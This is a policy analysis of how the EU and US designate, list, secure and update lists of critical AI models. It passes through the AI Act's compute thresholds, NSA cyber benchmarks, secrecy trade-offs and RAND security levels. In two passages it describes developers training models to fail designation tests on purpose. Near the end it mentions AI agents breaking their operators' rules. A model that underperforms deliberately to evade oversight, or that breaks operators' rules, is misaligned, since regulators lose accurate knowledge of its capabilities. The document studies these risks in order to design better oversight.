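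The Act's closest measures of dependence are reach and the number of end users. These would probably miss the triage model in the hospital example. Only 600 hospitals use it, far fewer than 10,000 business users, and if they all bought the tool from one software company, the developer of the underlying model might have only one registered business user. The office model would come closer to qualifying, even though its users could switch to a rival in a day.

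The Commission can update the annex and make the criteria more specific. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) reported that an internal document gave this work low priority for the year. A developer below the compute threshold can read the criteria but, apart from the figure of 10,000 business users, has little guidance on how much is enough to meet them.

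A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation made under the annex six months or more after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision, and the Commission may decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait at least another six months before asking again. Article 52 does not extend this right to models that qualified by compute. Their developers can object when they notify the Commission, but the article gives them no later chance to do so, even if the model no longer seems exceptional.

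### The list Europe has promised

Article 52 also requires the Commission to make sure a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. The Commission does not appear to have published one by late November 2026. The article sets no date for the first version, so it may not have missed a legal deadline.

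The list should be long. In April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the compute threshold within months. The European Commission presumably knows most of their names. Its AI Office has been receiving information from the developers of the most advanced models since 2025 and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

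Outsiders can guess much of the list because the threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is public. Epoch AI's compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but they put both models well above it. Outsiders can't tell how the Commission has used its judgement. A published list would show whether it has ever accepted a developer's argument against designating a well-known model, or designated a model below the threshold. The list would not rank the models, and it might not explain the Commission's decisions, since Article 52 requires only the names.

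The Commission has also been discreet in enforcement. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act, some of them about safety and security. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

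A regulator that designates models by capability must also be able to examine them. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described the Commission's weak position in the spring of 2026. OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but after four or five meetings with Anthropic, the Commission's spokesman could not say whether it would get access to Mythos. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to demand access, require changes, fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The AI Office still prefers to start with dialogue. In a separate regulation, the Commission set out how it will involve independent experts in evaluations and which procedural safeguards apply before it fines anyone.

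### How a model becomes a covered frontier model

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 and gave officials 60 days to set up the American designation procedure. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The Director of the NSA then decides whether it qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War.

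If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These are organisations that the developer and the government choose together, partly so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days are counted back from the partners' access, not from the public release, which could come weeks later.

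The order is ambiguous about what the NSA Director decides. It directs officials to set the threshold at which a model qualifies and assigns "such a determination" to the Director, which could mean setting the threshold or judging a particular model against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, and objects that nobody outside the NSA could then catch its mistakes.

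Cyber capability is the only criterion. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if a weapons programme would gain a lot by stealing it. The benchmark also doesn't measure who relies on a model. The NSA is a natural choice to judge hacking skill, but officials who wanted to add biology or dependence as criteria would need help from agencies whose staff have different expertise.

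The order's main purpose is also to review models rather than protect them. Designation brings the developer no guards, vetting or threat intelligence, although the order's opening section includes a promise to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. The order directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". That would help them find holes in their systems, but it would also make the models harder to protect, because more organisations would have access to the ones thieves most want.

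NSPM-11, signed three days later, contains the government's offer of security help. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes that offer as support for the order's objectives. Officials could easily decide to help the developers of covered frontier models first, but neither NSPM-11 nor the order requires this.

Developers do not have to take part. The order rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence or any other permission required before release. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if large developers decline, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the dangers. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any developers have declined.

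The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, which is a routine limit in presidential orders. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model therefore cannot use the order to sue, and the order offers no other appeal.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Training compute, or seven published criteria | Classified benchmark of cyber capability |
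| Who decides | European Commission | Director of the NSA |
| Must developers take part? | Yes, they must notify within two weeks | No |
| How a developer can object | Rebuttal with its notification; reassessment of designations after six months | No procedure in the order |
| What is public | The law, the threshold and the criteria; a list of models is required but apparently unpublished | The order, but not the threshold, the framework or the models covered |

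The American framework was due on 1 August. Four days later, De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House now intended to keep it secret. Officials had evidently completed some version by 13 October, when Conner asked who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework was still unpublished then, and no later publication is known.

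The order does not seem to require this much secrecy. It calls for a classified benchmarking process, but it doesn't require the framework for working with developers to be classified, and it lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The White House could therefore publish the framework without changing the order. Members of the public can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses, but the act exempts properly classified records, so a lawsuit is more likely to reveal the framework than the benchmarking process.

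### Two decisions without published criteria

The government had already intervened in two releases before the framework was due. The clearer case is the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. De Mooy gives 19 days, which is the count to 1 July, when Anthropic was due to start restoring access. The Congressional Research Service mentions only one model, but the directive named both.

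On 12 June Executive Order 14409 was ten days old, and the deadline for the benchmark was 50 days away. The suspension is therefore poor evidence of how the finished framework works, but it shows what the government could do without one. De Mooy describes the directive as an export control order, so its force came from powers the government already had. The ban on licensing in Executive Order 14409 did not help Anthropic, because it limits only what officials may do under one section of that order.

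Without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold that its competitors' models had not. They also could not tell what changed between 12 and 30 June. Anthropic may have fixed something, officials may have learned more about the models, or they may have decided that the directive was doing more harm than good. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks that built on the models learned without warning that the government could have the models switched off, with no defined process for restoring access.

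A government might argue that it has to move fast when it thinks a dangerous model is already in the wrong hands. That is a fair reason to skip long consultation before an emergency order, but a much weaker reason to say nothing afterwards. Officials could issue the order in an hour and still be required to give the company a written explanation within days, and the public a shorter one.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced milder restrictions that same summer. According to De Mooy, it was available only to selected organisations for two weeks. That is well within the order's 30 days, so the review appears to have worked roughly as intended. But De Mooy argues that the case showed the order doesn't define when the 30 days start, what would justify extending them, or what happens when they run out.

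She is more worried about the list of organisations that get early access. It had about 100 members in August, and the government had published no rules for joining. A bank on the list can repair its systems before attackers get a similar model, while a competitor that isn't on it has to wait. Researchers and smaller firms without contacts in Washington may never get on the list.

The title of Conner's article calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. De Mooy suspects that developers cooperate because they expect to lose more by resisting. That is plausible after June, when every other developer could see Anthropic lose access to two products at once, but neither writer cites a company that has confirmed it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects the industry's compliance.

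Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI, which tests models for the Commerce Department, to stop publishing reports of its assessments (De Mooy, who does not name the original source).

### What secrecy protects

A government has good reasons to hide at least part of a protection list. Most obviously, a public list would show thieves what to steal, though the risk depends on the entry. A spy service would have learned little from seeing Mythos on a list, since Anthropic had publicly restricted access to it. An entry for an unreleased model would reveal that the model exists and that American officials think highly of it. Listing the university laboratory's biology model from the earlier example would increase the risk of theft most, since thieves may never have heard of it and the laboratory is easy to break into.

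Publishing the test tasks also makes cheating easier. Suppose a benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, a model is designated if it solves at least 40, and one developer's model can solve 60. If the developer knows the tasks, it can train the model to fail 21 of them and escape designation without losing its other skills. If the tasks are secret, the developer would have to make the model about a third worse at hacking in general, which would show up in other tests and annoy customers. A realistic test may also include unpatched software flaws or methods that the NSA uses, which the agency could not publish without revealing them to attackers.

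These reasons support hiding the tasks much more strongly than hiding the pass mark of 40. A developer that knew the pass mark but not the tasks could build its own imitation of the test and aim for 39, but it could not be sure that the imitation was close enough. It can be sure of staying below a compute threshold, because it chooses how long to train.

Secrecy also helps only if the government can maintain it. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may target federal systems that hold sensitive details about models and cyber threats. A full list of critical models, with notes on who holds them and how well they are protected, would be among the most attractive files for attackers to steal. A journalist in Brussels raised a similar problem in May, asking how the European Commission would secure any access it got to Mythos. The Commission's spokesman gave no specifics.

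### What nobody outside can check

Errors in a secret process can go unnoticed for a long time. A test result can depend heavily on the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same puzzles showed. If the NSA's threshold lay between two such scores, the choice of harness would determine whether the model qualified. Agency staff might well choose sensibly, but neither Congress nor a developer who received only the verdict could tell whether they had.

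Secrecy also makes unequal treatment hard to detect. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and the NSA designates only one. The agency may have a good reason, or it may have run one model ten times and the other a hundred. Favouritism is also possible, since discretion, as De Mooy writes, rests on relationships and too often on politics. In the American scheme, the NSA also judges products that it wants to use, because NSPM-11 tells the security agencies to get the most advanced models to their own staff.

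The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and staff cleared to see classified material. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

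The proposal would probably catch technical errors, such as a badly chosen harness, but it would do less to prevent favouritism. The centres hold contracts with the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, and an assessor may hesitate to embarrass its main client. The proposal would also take time and money, which the Federation considers manageable because the centres already exist.

Developers can also act as a check if officials tell them which of their models are on the list, even if the list is kept from the public. Owners of infrastructure on the Section 9 list received confidential notices, which revealed nothing to thieves but let owners point out mistakes. A list of protected models could use almost the same arrangement. Developers would also need a way to request a review, because those whose models were wrongly left off would receive no notice.

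### Public thresholds with classified tests

De Mooy proposes a compromise modelled on export controls. For decades the American government has published figures in its export rules, such as the key length of an encryption product or the performance of a computer, so that companies could tell whether the rules applied, while keeping its assessment methods secret. For AI, officials would publish a screen based on compute or capability and keep the detailed hacking tests classified. A developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will want to review the model.

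The comparison with encryption is imperfect, because any engineer can check whether a key is 56 bits long, but there is no equally exact number for hacking skill. A published threshold for AI will therefore tend to be either exact but crude, like compute, or relevant but vague, like "automated cyber capabilities". De Mooy accepts that compute is only a screen and wants other triggers as well, including signs that later training has changed what a model can do.

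In a workable version, officials might publish a practice test, consisting of a simulated attack on a network that developers can download, and announce that they will review any model that completes the attack in at least one of 50 attempts. The NSA would use a different, classified network to decide whether the model qualifies. Some developers would train their models to fail the practice test. To discourage this, the agency would keep the right to review any other model, much as the European Commission can designate models below its compute threshold. Europe already has most of this design, with a public threshold backed by wider criteria, but it lacks a published list that would let outsiders see how the Commission applies them.

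De Mooy also wants a maximum period for review after the test, with five possible outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Officials would give written reasons for each decision, with narrow redactions, and the developer could appeal to a different government authority. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

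Most of this would suit a protection list, but the last rule would have to be reversed, so that a model keeps its protection if officials miss the deadline.

She also claims that regulated companies have such rights "in every other domain", including export controls. This overstates companies' rights under export controls, because American law largely exempts those decisions from the ordinary rules under which courts review federal agencies. The June directive was an export control order, so a developer in Anthropic's position would need a right of appeal written into export control law as well as into any new framework for reviewing models.

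Congress could legislate for more openness, and several proposals were circulating by the summer of 2026, though none would create a list of models to protect. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would introduce transparency rules, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. A separate bill would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious AI incidents. Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

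How much of a protection list a government publishes should depend on the harm the list addresses. A list meant to prevent theft would contain unreleased models, research teams and obscure laboratories, and officials should keep nearly all of it secret. A list meant to keep services running is useful to the public, because a hospital can arrange a backup only if it knows it shares a supplier with hundreds of others. European supervisors and the British Treasury already name the technology companies that finance depends on, and they can do so without publishing how each bank would fail. A government could likewise name a widely used model without revealing its weak points or how long users would need to switch to another.

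For the secret part, officials could still publish yearly figures on how many models they examined, how long this took and what they decided, as De Mooy suggests for the American reviews. But so few American companies are at the frontier that if the figures showed one restricted model that year, reporters would soon work out which it was. That matters little for a model already on general sale, since its customers would have noticed the restriction. It could matter a good deal for an unreleased model, which officials could leave out of the figures until the developer had announced it.

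## Keeping the list current

A list of critical models, whether secret or public, needs frequent revision because models change much faster than dams or power stations. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on Epoch AI's general index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, including Claude 3 Opus. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days, and the median was about seven weeks. At that pace, a government that reviewed its list every January would miss about seven changes of leader between reviews.

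Not every change of leader matters, because Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score, however small. In February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9, compared with 154.7 for the previous leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, but the margins of error overlap heavily. Officials who sorted models into a few broad tiers would have put both in the same one. Officials who watch only the leader could also miss important models. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 161.0 when it came out on 9 June 2026, just behind GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, yet the government was worried enough to restrict it three days after its release.

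The scores also change, because Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds tests and models. GPT-5.5 Pro led the open-weight Kimi K2.6 by 8 points in one edition and by 10 in another, although neither model had changed. A government that wrote a fixed score into its rules would have to specify the edition too.

Model names go out of date even faster than rankings. If officials had listed GPT-6 Astra when it came out in September 2026, they would have had to revise the entry by 17 November, when Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

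### Why a fixed compute threshold ages

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 3.3 × 10^24 in a year and 1.1 × 10^24 in two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a similar estimate, that the compute needed halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year.

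Comparing individual models can give a much higher rate. In Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7 with about a seventh of the training compute of GPT-5, which had scored 150.0 eight and a half months earlier. That is equivalent to a 15-fold improvement in a year. However, Epoch AI calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and if the true figure were half as large, the rate would be less than sixfold. A developer that comes later can also learn from what others have published. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take between 7 × 10^23 and 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year.

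V4-Pro also shows how a threshold can miss a capable model. Epoch AI estimates that it took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 3 percent below the European threshold.

More and more models cross the threshold because developers can afford larger training runs. By June 2025, at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Epoch AI has since identified 33, plus 22 that are probably below the threshold but could be above it. This is the latest known count, but it is already out of date because it omits Grok 4 and GPT-5, both of which Epoch AI estimates to be well above 10^25 FLOP.

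Counting is difficult because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI often has to estimate it from test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model it puts at 10^25 FLOP could easily have used half or twice that amount.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will cross fixed thresholds by 2028. It assumes that the compute used for AI will grow about fourfold a year, that 30 to 40 percent of it will go to training released models, and that developers will divide this share between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. It also forecasts how many models will fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

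| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column counts one year's models, while the other two are running totals. A fairer comparison for 2028 is 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP against 15 near the largest run. Officials could examine 15 models a year without much change in staff, but the fixed threshold would give them more work every year.

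The forecast did well when Kumar and Manning tested it on data from 2020 to 2023, but much of the data used to build it came from those same years. It probably undercounts models, because it relies on a database of notable models and does not include other companies' adapted versions of them.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24. Its scenarios range from 10 to 80 models for that date and from 61 to 528 by 2030. Even at the low end, a government that keeps a fixed threshold will have to deal with many more models.

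### How an entry can go out of date

A listed model can become less important when another developer releases a new one, even if the listed model itself hasn't changed. This kind of change is the easiest to notice because developers usually announce their releases.

Updates are harder to follow when the name stays the same. Epoch AI's table lists the April, June and September 2025 versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash separately. The September version scored about 3 points higher than the June version, though with a wide margin of error. Further training can make a bigger difference. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's R1 and V3 as one model in its forecast because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. But the May 2025 version of R1 scored 142.0, compared with 137.1 for the March version of V3. Officials who used the same rule would have had one entry for two models about 5 points apart.

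Better software around a model can also make it more capable without changing its weights. The person who writes that software may have no connection to the model's developer and may not know the model is on a list.

A model can become important gradually, as more people use it, without a new release. Suppose a health ministry lists any model that more than 500 hospitals rely on. A triage tool that starts with 300 hospitals and gains 20 a month would pass that threshold in the eleventh month, even if the tool itself hadn't changed.

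A public leak immediately ends the need to keep a model secret. If only a single spy service has stolen the model, the owner should keep guarding it, because criminals and other governments still don't have it. Officials may want to rank it lower, though, since the most capable thief already has it.

### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

The US Department of Defense spent three decades trying to maintain a list of fast-moving technologies. A 1979 export law required it to identify American technologies that would give another country a significant military advance if exported. The department published its first Militarily Critical Technologies List in 1980, mainly to guide decisions on export licences. The list eventually had 20 sections, on subjects from lasers to biology, and more than 500 data sheets on individual technologies.

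The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 1982 that the Commerce Department, which reviews many of these licences, found the list too vague to use. By 2006 the list was also badly out of date. Officials aimed to update every section at least every four years, but 9 of the 20 had not changed since 1996, according to GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006). That same year, the Air Force told its staff not to use the list because it doubted the list's accuracy.

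GAO also criticised how officials updated the list. Volunteers from government, industry and universities drafted the updates, and some of the chosen experts were too busy to take part. Officials then sent the drafts to about 20 defence offices for checking and assumed that any office that did not reply within 30 days agreed. Five offices told GAO they received drafts but never commented, and eight said they lacked the expertise to judge them. The officials in charge thought the process worked well because they got few comments.

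The department tried to fix the list by doubling its annual budget to $4 million and, in 2008, shortening the interval between updates from four years to two. Staff updated 15 of the 20 sections in 2009. The department then cut the budget to about $1.5 million, stopped updates in 2011 and disbanded the expert groups, according to GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013). It took the public version offline and put a warning on the restricted one. The section on information security, one of the fastest-moving subjects, had received only one full update in six years.

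Export officials had little trouble doing without the list. The Pentagon office that advises on licences had 50 engineers and an informal network of experts, who knew about new technologies before anyone could write them up. An official from the list programme objected that this left no record of decisions and did not ensure that officials applied the same criteria each time. The objection was fair, but the engineers' knowledge was at least current.

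Other offices relied on the list. One used it to decide which weapon parts needed protection from tampering, and another used it to identify the technologies foreign spies were targeting. The second office could not find a good replacement and planned to write its own list, which would take staff from other work.

The department could not abolish the list because the law still required one, so in 2015 it asked for an exemption. The Commerce Department objected that an exemption would need renewing every year and might complicate the renewal of the export law, and the request failed. A year later, the DoD Inspector General (2016) called the list ineffective and warned that people might still be making decisions from its old contents. Management agreed to direct staff to two export control lists instead.

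Congress has since required another list. Wiley Connect's *GAO Highlights Key Tech Security Efforts—and Gaps—at DOD* explains that a 2019 defence law requires the list to cover essential technologies, research and weapons programmes, and to be updated every year. In February 2020 the department began what GAO describes as a four-step process of identifying the items, telling the relevant offices, protecting the items and assessing the results. But the department had not decided how to formally share future lists with everyone who needed them, and GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* recommended that it settle this.

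The older list failed partly because nobody matched the deadlines to the budget. Updating 500 data sheets every two years for $4 million a year costs $16,000 per update. At that price, a government could review 30 AI models every quarter for about $1.9 million a year. It would probably have to pay more, since running hacking tests costs more than revising a document, but a short list should still be affordable. Officials also need some power to end the list, so that the law doesn't force them to keep a useless one.

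### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review dates | Staff time, even when nothing has changed | Changes between reviews |
| Triggers for an early review | Monitoring and false alarms | Gradual changes and events nobody reports |
| Thresholds tied to the largest training run | Regular recalculation, and less certainty for developers | Efficient models and small specialised ones |
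| Automatic expiry | Renewing entries that still matter | Important entries that officials forget to renew |
| Delegated power to amend | Rules that are harder for companies to predict | Problems that officials choose not to act on |
| Duties on companies to notify | Paperwork, and a law to require it | Foreign developers, and uses that a developer can't see |

Fixed review dates are simple, but a yearly review is too slow to protect secrets. Suppose a new model is worth guarding for four months after its release, about the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026. If releases are spread evenly through the year, a yearly review will reach only a third of the models in time. A quarterly review will reach all of them, but on average six weeks after release, when more than a third of the four months has passed. Yearly reviews work better for models listed because of dependence on them,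 provided that use grows slowly.

**Triggers** are events that start a review, such as a plan for a large training run, a surprising test result or a jump in users. The Pentagon already adds items to the US Munitions List, one of its replacement lists, this way. A senior official told the DoD Inspector General that officials add a technology when it becomes important enough and they know enough about it, instead of waiting for a two-year cycle.

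OpenAI released six numbered versions, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, in under nine months, and fully reviewing each one would have wasted some effort. GPT-5.1 scored about the same as GPT-5, whereas GPT-5.2, released a month later, scored 4 points higher. A quick test of each version could show which ones need a full review. A review trigger based on user numbers should compare the current number with the number at the last review, not with the previous month's. If the number of users grows by 5 percent a month, it doubles in just over 14 months but never sets off a trigger that requires a 20 percent monthly rise. Measured from the last review, growth passes 20 percent in the fourth month.

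**Relative thresholds** keep the workload steady, as the forecasts in the table suggest. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator resets the threshold every three months based on the largest existing model. One unusually large training run can raise this threshold too far. Before February 2025, the largest run in Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24. xAI then released Grok-3, with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, which would have raised the threshold ninefold at the next reset. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month with an estimated 3.4 × 10^25, would have fallen below the new threshold, although it scored within a point of o1, the leading model.

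The withdrawn American export rule had a similar weakness because it also compared models by compute, and its threshold could rise with the largest open-weight model. A relative threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to test, but officials should not remove a model from the list just because someone else has trained a bigger one.

**Automatic expiry** removes an entry on a set date unless officials renew it. If each section of the Pentagon's list had expired two years after its last update, most of the list would have disappeared in 2011, and nobody could have mistaken it for current advice. But the same rule could remove a hospital model from a list because an office was short of staff. Letting a frontier model's entry lapse by mistake would be worse, because renewing it later could not bring back stolen weights. Officials could let entries based on secrecy expire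 after six months, and warn a named official a month before. Entries based on dependence should stay until somebody checks how users would cope without the model, and should show the date of the last check.

**Delegated power to amend** lets an agency change thresholds and criteria without waiting for a legislature. Kumar and Manning note that the European AI Office could raise or lower its threshold, and that the American export control office could do the same under a rule that has since been withdrawn. The power is useful only if the agency uses it, and as of April 2026 the European Commission had not committed to doing so. A law could require the agency to publish a decision every year, even if it decides to leave the threshold unchanged.

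**Duties to notify** give officials information that outsiders can't get. Developers could settle whether the 22 doubtful models on Epoch AI's list passed 10^25 FLOP by reporting how much compute they used to train each one. Officials would also want to know about planned training runs, major updates, suspected thefts and planned retirement dates. They would still have to ask hospitals whether they use tools built on a model, because neither the EU's compulsory notices nor the voluntary American scheme would show how many do.

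Several remedies work well together, though none is enough alone. Officials would learn about most new models and updates from notifications, and triggers would get the important ones reviewed at once. A short quarterly check could catch slower changes, including better tools and growing use. Most of the cost would come from testing, so officials should save full tests for models whose place on the list might change.

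### When a model should leave the list

A listed model's secrets lose most of their value to thieves once a free model matches it in the skills that put it on the list. The timing depends partly on the thief. A rival government can run a large open-weight model in a data centre, but a small gang may have only an ordinary computer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several general measures. A closed model could therefore offer little to a rival government after a few months but still be useful to a gang that got access to hardware it could not normally afford.

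Special protection can stop being worth its cost before an open-weight model has fully caught up. Suppose protection costs $2 million a month and cuts the chance of theft that month by one percentage point. Suppose also that a theft would do $100 million of harm for each month of lead the thief gained. With eight months of lead left, a theft would do $800 million of harm, so a month of protection would prevent an expected $8 million of it. With two months left, it would prevent $2 million, which only matches its cost. These figures are invented, and in practice nobody knows exactly how much lead is left. Officials who are unsure should keep the protection longer, because the money wasted by removing it too late matters less than a theft that can't be undone.

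Uncertain estimates can also move a model on and off the list repeatedly. To avoid this, officials could set a higher standard for joining the list than for staying on it. They might add a model when its lead is at least six months and remove it only when two tests in a row put the lead below two months. A model whose estimated lead moved between three and five months would then keep its current status, whether on or off the list.

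Before removing a model from the list, officials should ask its developer whether the model's weights would reveal unpublished methods that the company still uses. If so, the old model may still deserve protection because it could reveal how newer models are made. If officials do remove it, they should record why, so that their successors can learn from the decision.

A model can stay on the list because people depend on it, long after its secrets no longer matter. Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027 and an open-weight model matches it that summer. A software company builds a triage tool on the older model because it is cheap and well tested, and by the end of 2028, 600 hospitals use the tool. The model could leave the list of theft risks in 2027 and join the list of models that need to keep running in 2028, without any change to its weights.

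The tool should leave the second list when losing it would no longer do serious harm, because the hospitals have either switched to something else or have a tested backup. A fall in the number of users is weaker evidence, because the first hospitals to switch will probably be those with the most money and technical staff. If 600 hospitals use the tool and 15 switch every month, it will drop below a threshold of 500 in the seventh month. The 495 hospitals that remain may be the ones that would cope worst without it, so the ministry should check on them before removing the tool from the list.

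The developer may want to retire the model first. Old models take up servers that a company could use for newer ones, and a planned retirement would cut off the hospitals as a power cut would, though with some warning. A month's notice might be enough for one hospital that needs two weeks to switch, but not for 600 that all want help from the same few suppliers. Officials should review the entry as soon as the developer announces a retirement.

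By this stage, the model is easier to keep running in one respect, because extra copies no longer help thieves much. The developer can give copies to several hosting companies, or even publish the weights.

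## What protection a listed model would get, and the incentives this creates

A list protects models only if someone acts on it, so officials have to decide how much security models in each tier should get and who pays for it. Companies will respond to those decisions, and some responses could undermine the list.

### Five levels of security

RAND rates security by the strongest attacker it should stop. For a study of model weights, RAND worked with security experts to sort hacking operations into five categories by the attackers' resources and skill. Each category corresponds to a security level, from SL1 to SL5.

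| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Models it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Models whose theft would hardly matter |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Closed models that are not on the list |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and disloyal employees | Listed models that criminals could use |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | Listed models with a lead of some months |
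| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Models whose theft would threaten national security |

The last column is a suggestion, not part of RAND's scale. It fits RAND's expectation that developers might one day match security measures to each model's assessed risk, and protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them.

Officials would also have to consider who could use a stolen model. A very large model is most useful to a state or a rival developer with a data centre, so SL3 would mainly stop thieves who have less use for it. The small biology model in the earlier example might run on hardware that a terrorist group could afford. Raising security from SL1 to SL3 at the university laboratory that holds it might therefore prevent more harm than raising a large developer's security from SL3 to SL4.

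RAND describes the categories of attacker as thresholds on a continuum. A developer just short of SL4 may be almost as secure as one that just reaches it, so a government should be careful about attaching large payments or penalties to a single level.

The security levels address the theft of weights, so they don't help much with a list of models that must keep running. A hospital triage tool could have SL5 security and still become unavailable if its supplier went bankrupt. For that list, the equivalent of a security level would be a maximum time for switching to a backup, and the hospitals would have to show in a drill that they could meet it.

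### What developers have promised

In August 2025, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* compared two developers' published plans with the scale. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. That should keep out opportunistic professionals, but not cybercrime gangs or insiders. OpenAI made no commitment to specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo, also the lead author of RAND's study, concluded that no existing facility or security plan could protect a frontier model from the most capable states while allowing full use of it.

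Both companies may have changed their plans since then. A plan is also only a promise, and it doesn't show how hard it would be to break in. Outsiders cannot easily check the defences, because developers have good reasons to keep the details private.

Some outside checks are due soon, though they may not answer this question. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. They also committed to minimum standards by 31 January 2027 for internal controls that should stop models from getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could confirm that these controls work without testing whether a spy could copy the weights.

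### Help from the security agencies

The partnerships that the White House ordered in NSPM-11 are the closest thing to a package of protection for important models. They can include threat intelligence, staff vetting, protection from malicious distillation, and the kind of technical support that the Pentagon's industrial suppliers get. Vetting would help most from SL3 upwards, where the attackers include employees. Threat intelligence matters most at SL4 and SL5, because a company is unlikely to learn on its own what a foreign spy service is planning.

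The agencies had until 3 October 2026 to develop these partnerships. As of early December, neither they nor any company was known to have announced one. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because both sides might prefer to keep an agreement quiet.

Developers and agencies have cooperated in other ways. In the autumn, the NSA, CISA and the standards agency NIST published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of frontier models, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports. The practices cover cases where AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, break their operators' rules. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, confirm that they have contained an agent before letting it resume work, and notify the government. The guidance is for accidents rather than thefts, but a developer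 that can detect its own agent misbehaving may also be better at noticing an intruder.

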